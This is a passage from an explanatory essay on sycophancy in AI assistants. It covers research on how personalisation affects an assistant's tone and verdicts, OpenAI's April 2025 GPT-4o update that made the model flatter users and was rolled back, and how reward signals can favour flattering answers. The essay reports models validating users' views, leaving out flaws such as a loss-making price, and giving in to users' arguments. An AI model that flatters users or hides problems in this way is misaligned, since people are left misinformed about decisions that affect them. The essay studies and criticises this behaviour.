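Giving the models information about the user made their answers gentler in both moral judgements and personal advice. The moral verdicts stayed the same, and the personal advice challenged the user's view of the problem more often. This is good evidence that tone and verdict can change independently.

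However, an answer can challenge users without correcting them. The models often reinterpreted a problem in terms of the user's personality. For example, an assistant could tell Anna that she is afraid of charging more because she is agreeable. That would question her view of the problem without mentioning that she loses £1 a box. The percentages also show how often one answer had more of a quality, not how much more.

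The benefit disappeared in debates. When a user agreed or disagreed with a model's argument, the version given a description of the user was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models are more critical when advising a person than when talking to them as an equal. If so, Anna may get a franker answer by asking for advice on her plan than by arguing for it.

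### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

The best-known case of sycophancy involved a shared model rather than a personalised one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

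OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

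In an invented example, the honest answer about Anna's plan scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while the flattering answer scores 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Neither signal has changed, but the flattering answer now scores higher. Training then makes the model more likely to give that answer to everyone, including users like Ben who would have preferred the honest answer.

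OpenAI's checks didn't stop it from releasing the sycophantic model. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. The users' reaction was unlikely to reveal the problem, because user feedback had trained the model to write answers that please people when they read them.

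Memory's role in the episode is less clear. OpenAI saw cases where it made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

#### Do people usually prefer agreement?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three public datasets of people's choices between answers and found that people chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the correct response, so human feedback does not always teach flattery.

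Users' unjustified claims about morality or their relationships are an important exception to the averages. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer to these claims by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own messages, as people do when they press thumbs-up in ChatGPT. People may value frank answers more when those answers are addressed to somebody else, although the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

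Developers can introduce the same bias without any human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalised answers that challenge those views. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

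They trained Llama 3.2 3B with 20 such sets of instructions, and again with 20 sets that rewarded the opposite values. The average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The effect is small, but it shows why a developer who wants a supportive assistant should define support to include telling Anna about her price.

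### Should there be limits on personalisation?

*The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024) argues that personalisation could make models more useful and include people whom a shared model serves badly, but that it could also reinforce users' biases, make people dependent on a model and divide society into groups that receive different information. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three levels of control: the law sets restrictions that nobody can remove, companies add their own rules, and users adjust the rest.

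It is harder to decide which matters should be left to the user. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect people's differing values. It can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a given population would. Any of the three could apply to whether Anna's menu is appealing, because reasonable people can disagree about that, but not to whether a box that costs £9 makes a profit at £8. A sensible limit would therefore let her choose the tone but require every version of the answer to include the loss.

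Many verdicts fall between these extremes. If the price were £10 and the question were whether enough people would pay it, a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one could both be defensible. A company that doesn't let its assistant adapt such verdicts to the user has to choose how optimistic the assistant should be with everyone.

The main reply to those who want strict limits on personalisation is that a shared default also imposes a tone. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that, with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". The faulty update was a shared default, so refusing to personalise would not have prevented it. A blunt default also does harm if someone like Anna stops reading after the first harsh sentence or stops asking for advice. In response to the episode, OpenAI promised both stronger safeguards for honesty and more user control over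 how ChatGPT behaves.

The reply is convincing about tone but less so about verdicts. Anna can notice that an assistant is warm and ask it to stop, but if it leaves out a flaw, she has no reason to change the setting because she can't see the omission.

#### Choosing in the moment and on reflection

Respecting users' preferences also requires deciding which of their preferences count. Anna might give the flattering answer a thumbs-up on the day she reads it and regret it three months later, after losing £6,000. Her later opinion reflects what the answer did for her as well as how much she enjoyed reading it. Nearly all the preference pairs in the experiments on personalisation record immediate choices, like her thumbs-up.

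Kelley and Riedl built a set of 250 scenarios in which a user's stated goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as a person who wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts. One copy of Qwen3 235B played a user who argued for the preference over ten rounds, and another played an adviser, which increasingly gave in. A description of the user made no significant difference by itself, but the adviser gave in more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experience. A language model wrote both the goals and the preferences, so the test shows that an assistant can abandon a stated goal, but it doesn't show which of the two a real person would endorse.

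After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when the harm becomes obvious, but users can't judge an answer in hindsight unless they know what it left out. Anna, for example, might blame the failure on her customers and remain grateful for the encouragement.

An assistant could instead ask her, before she has a plan to defend, whether she wants to hear about serious problems in her work even when they're discouraging. If she says yes, the assistant can follow her preference for encouragement in its tone and this answer in its verdicts. She could still ask for only the strengths of her plan. That would be a request for a one-sided text, like the glowing review, and she would know that the weaknesses were missing.
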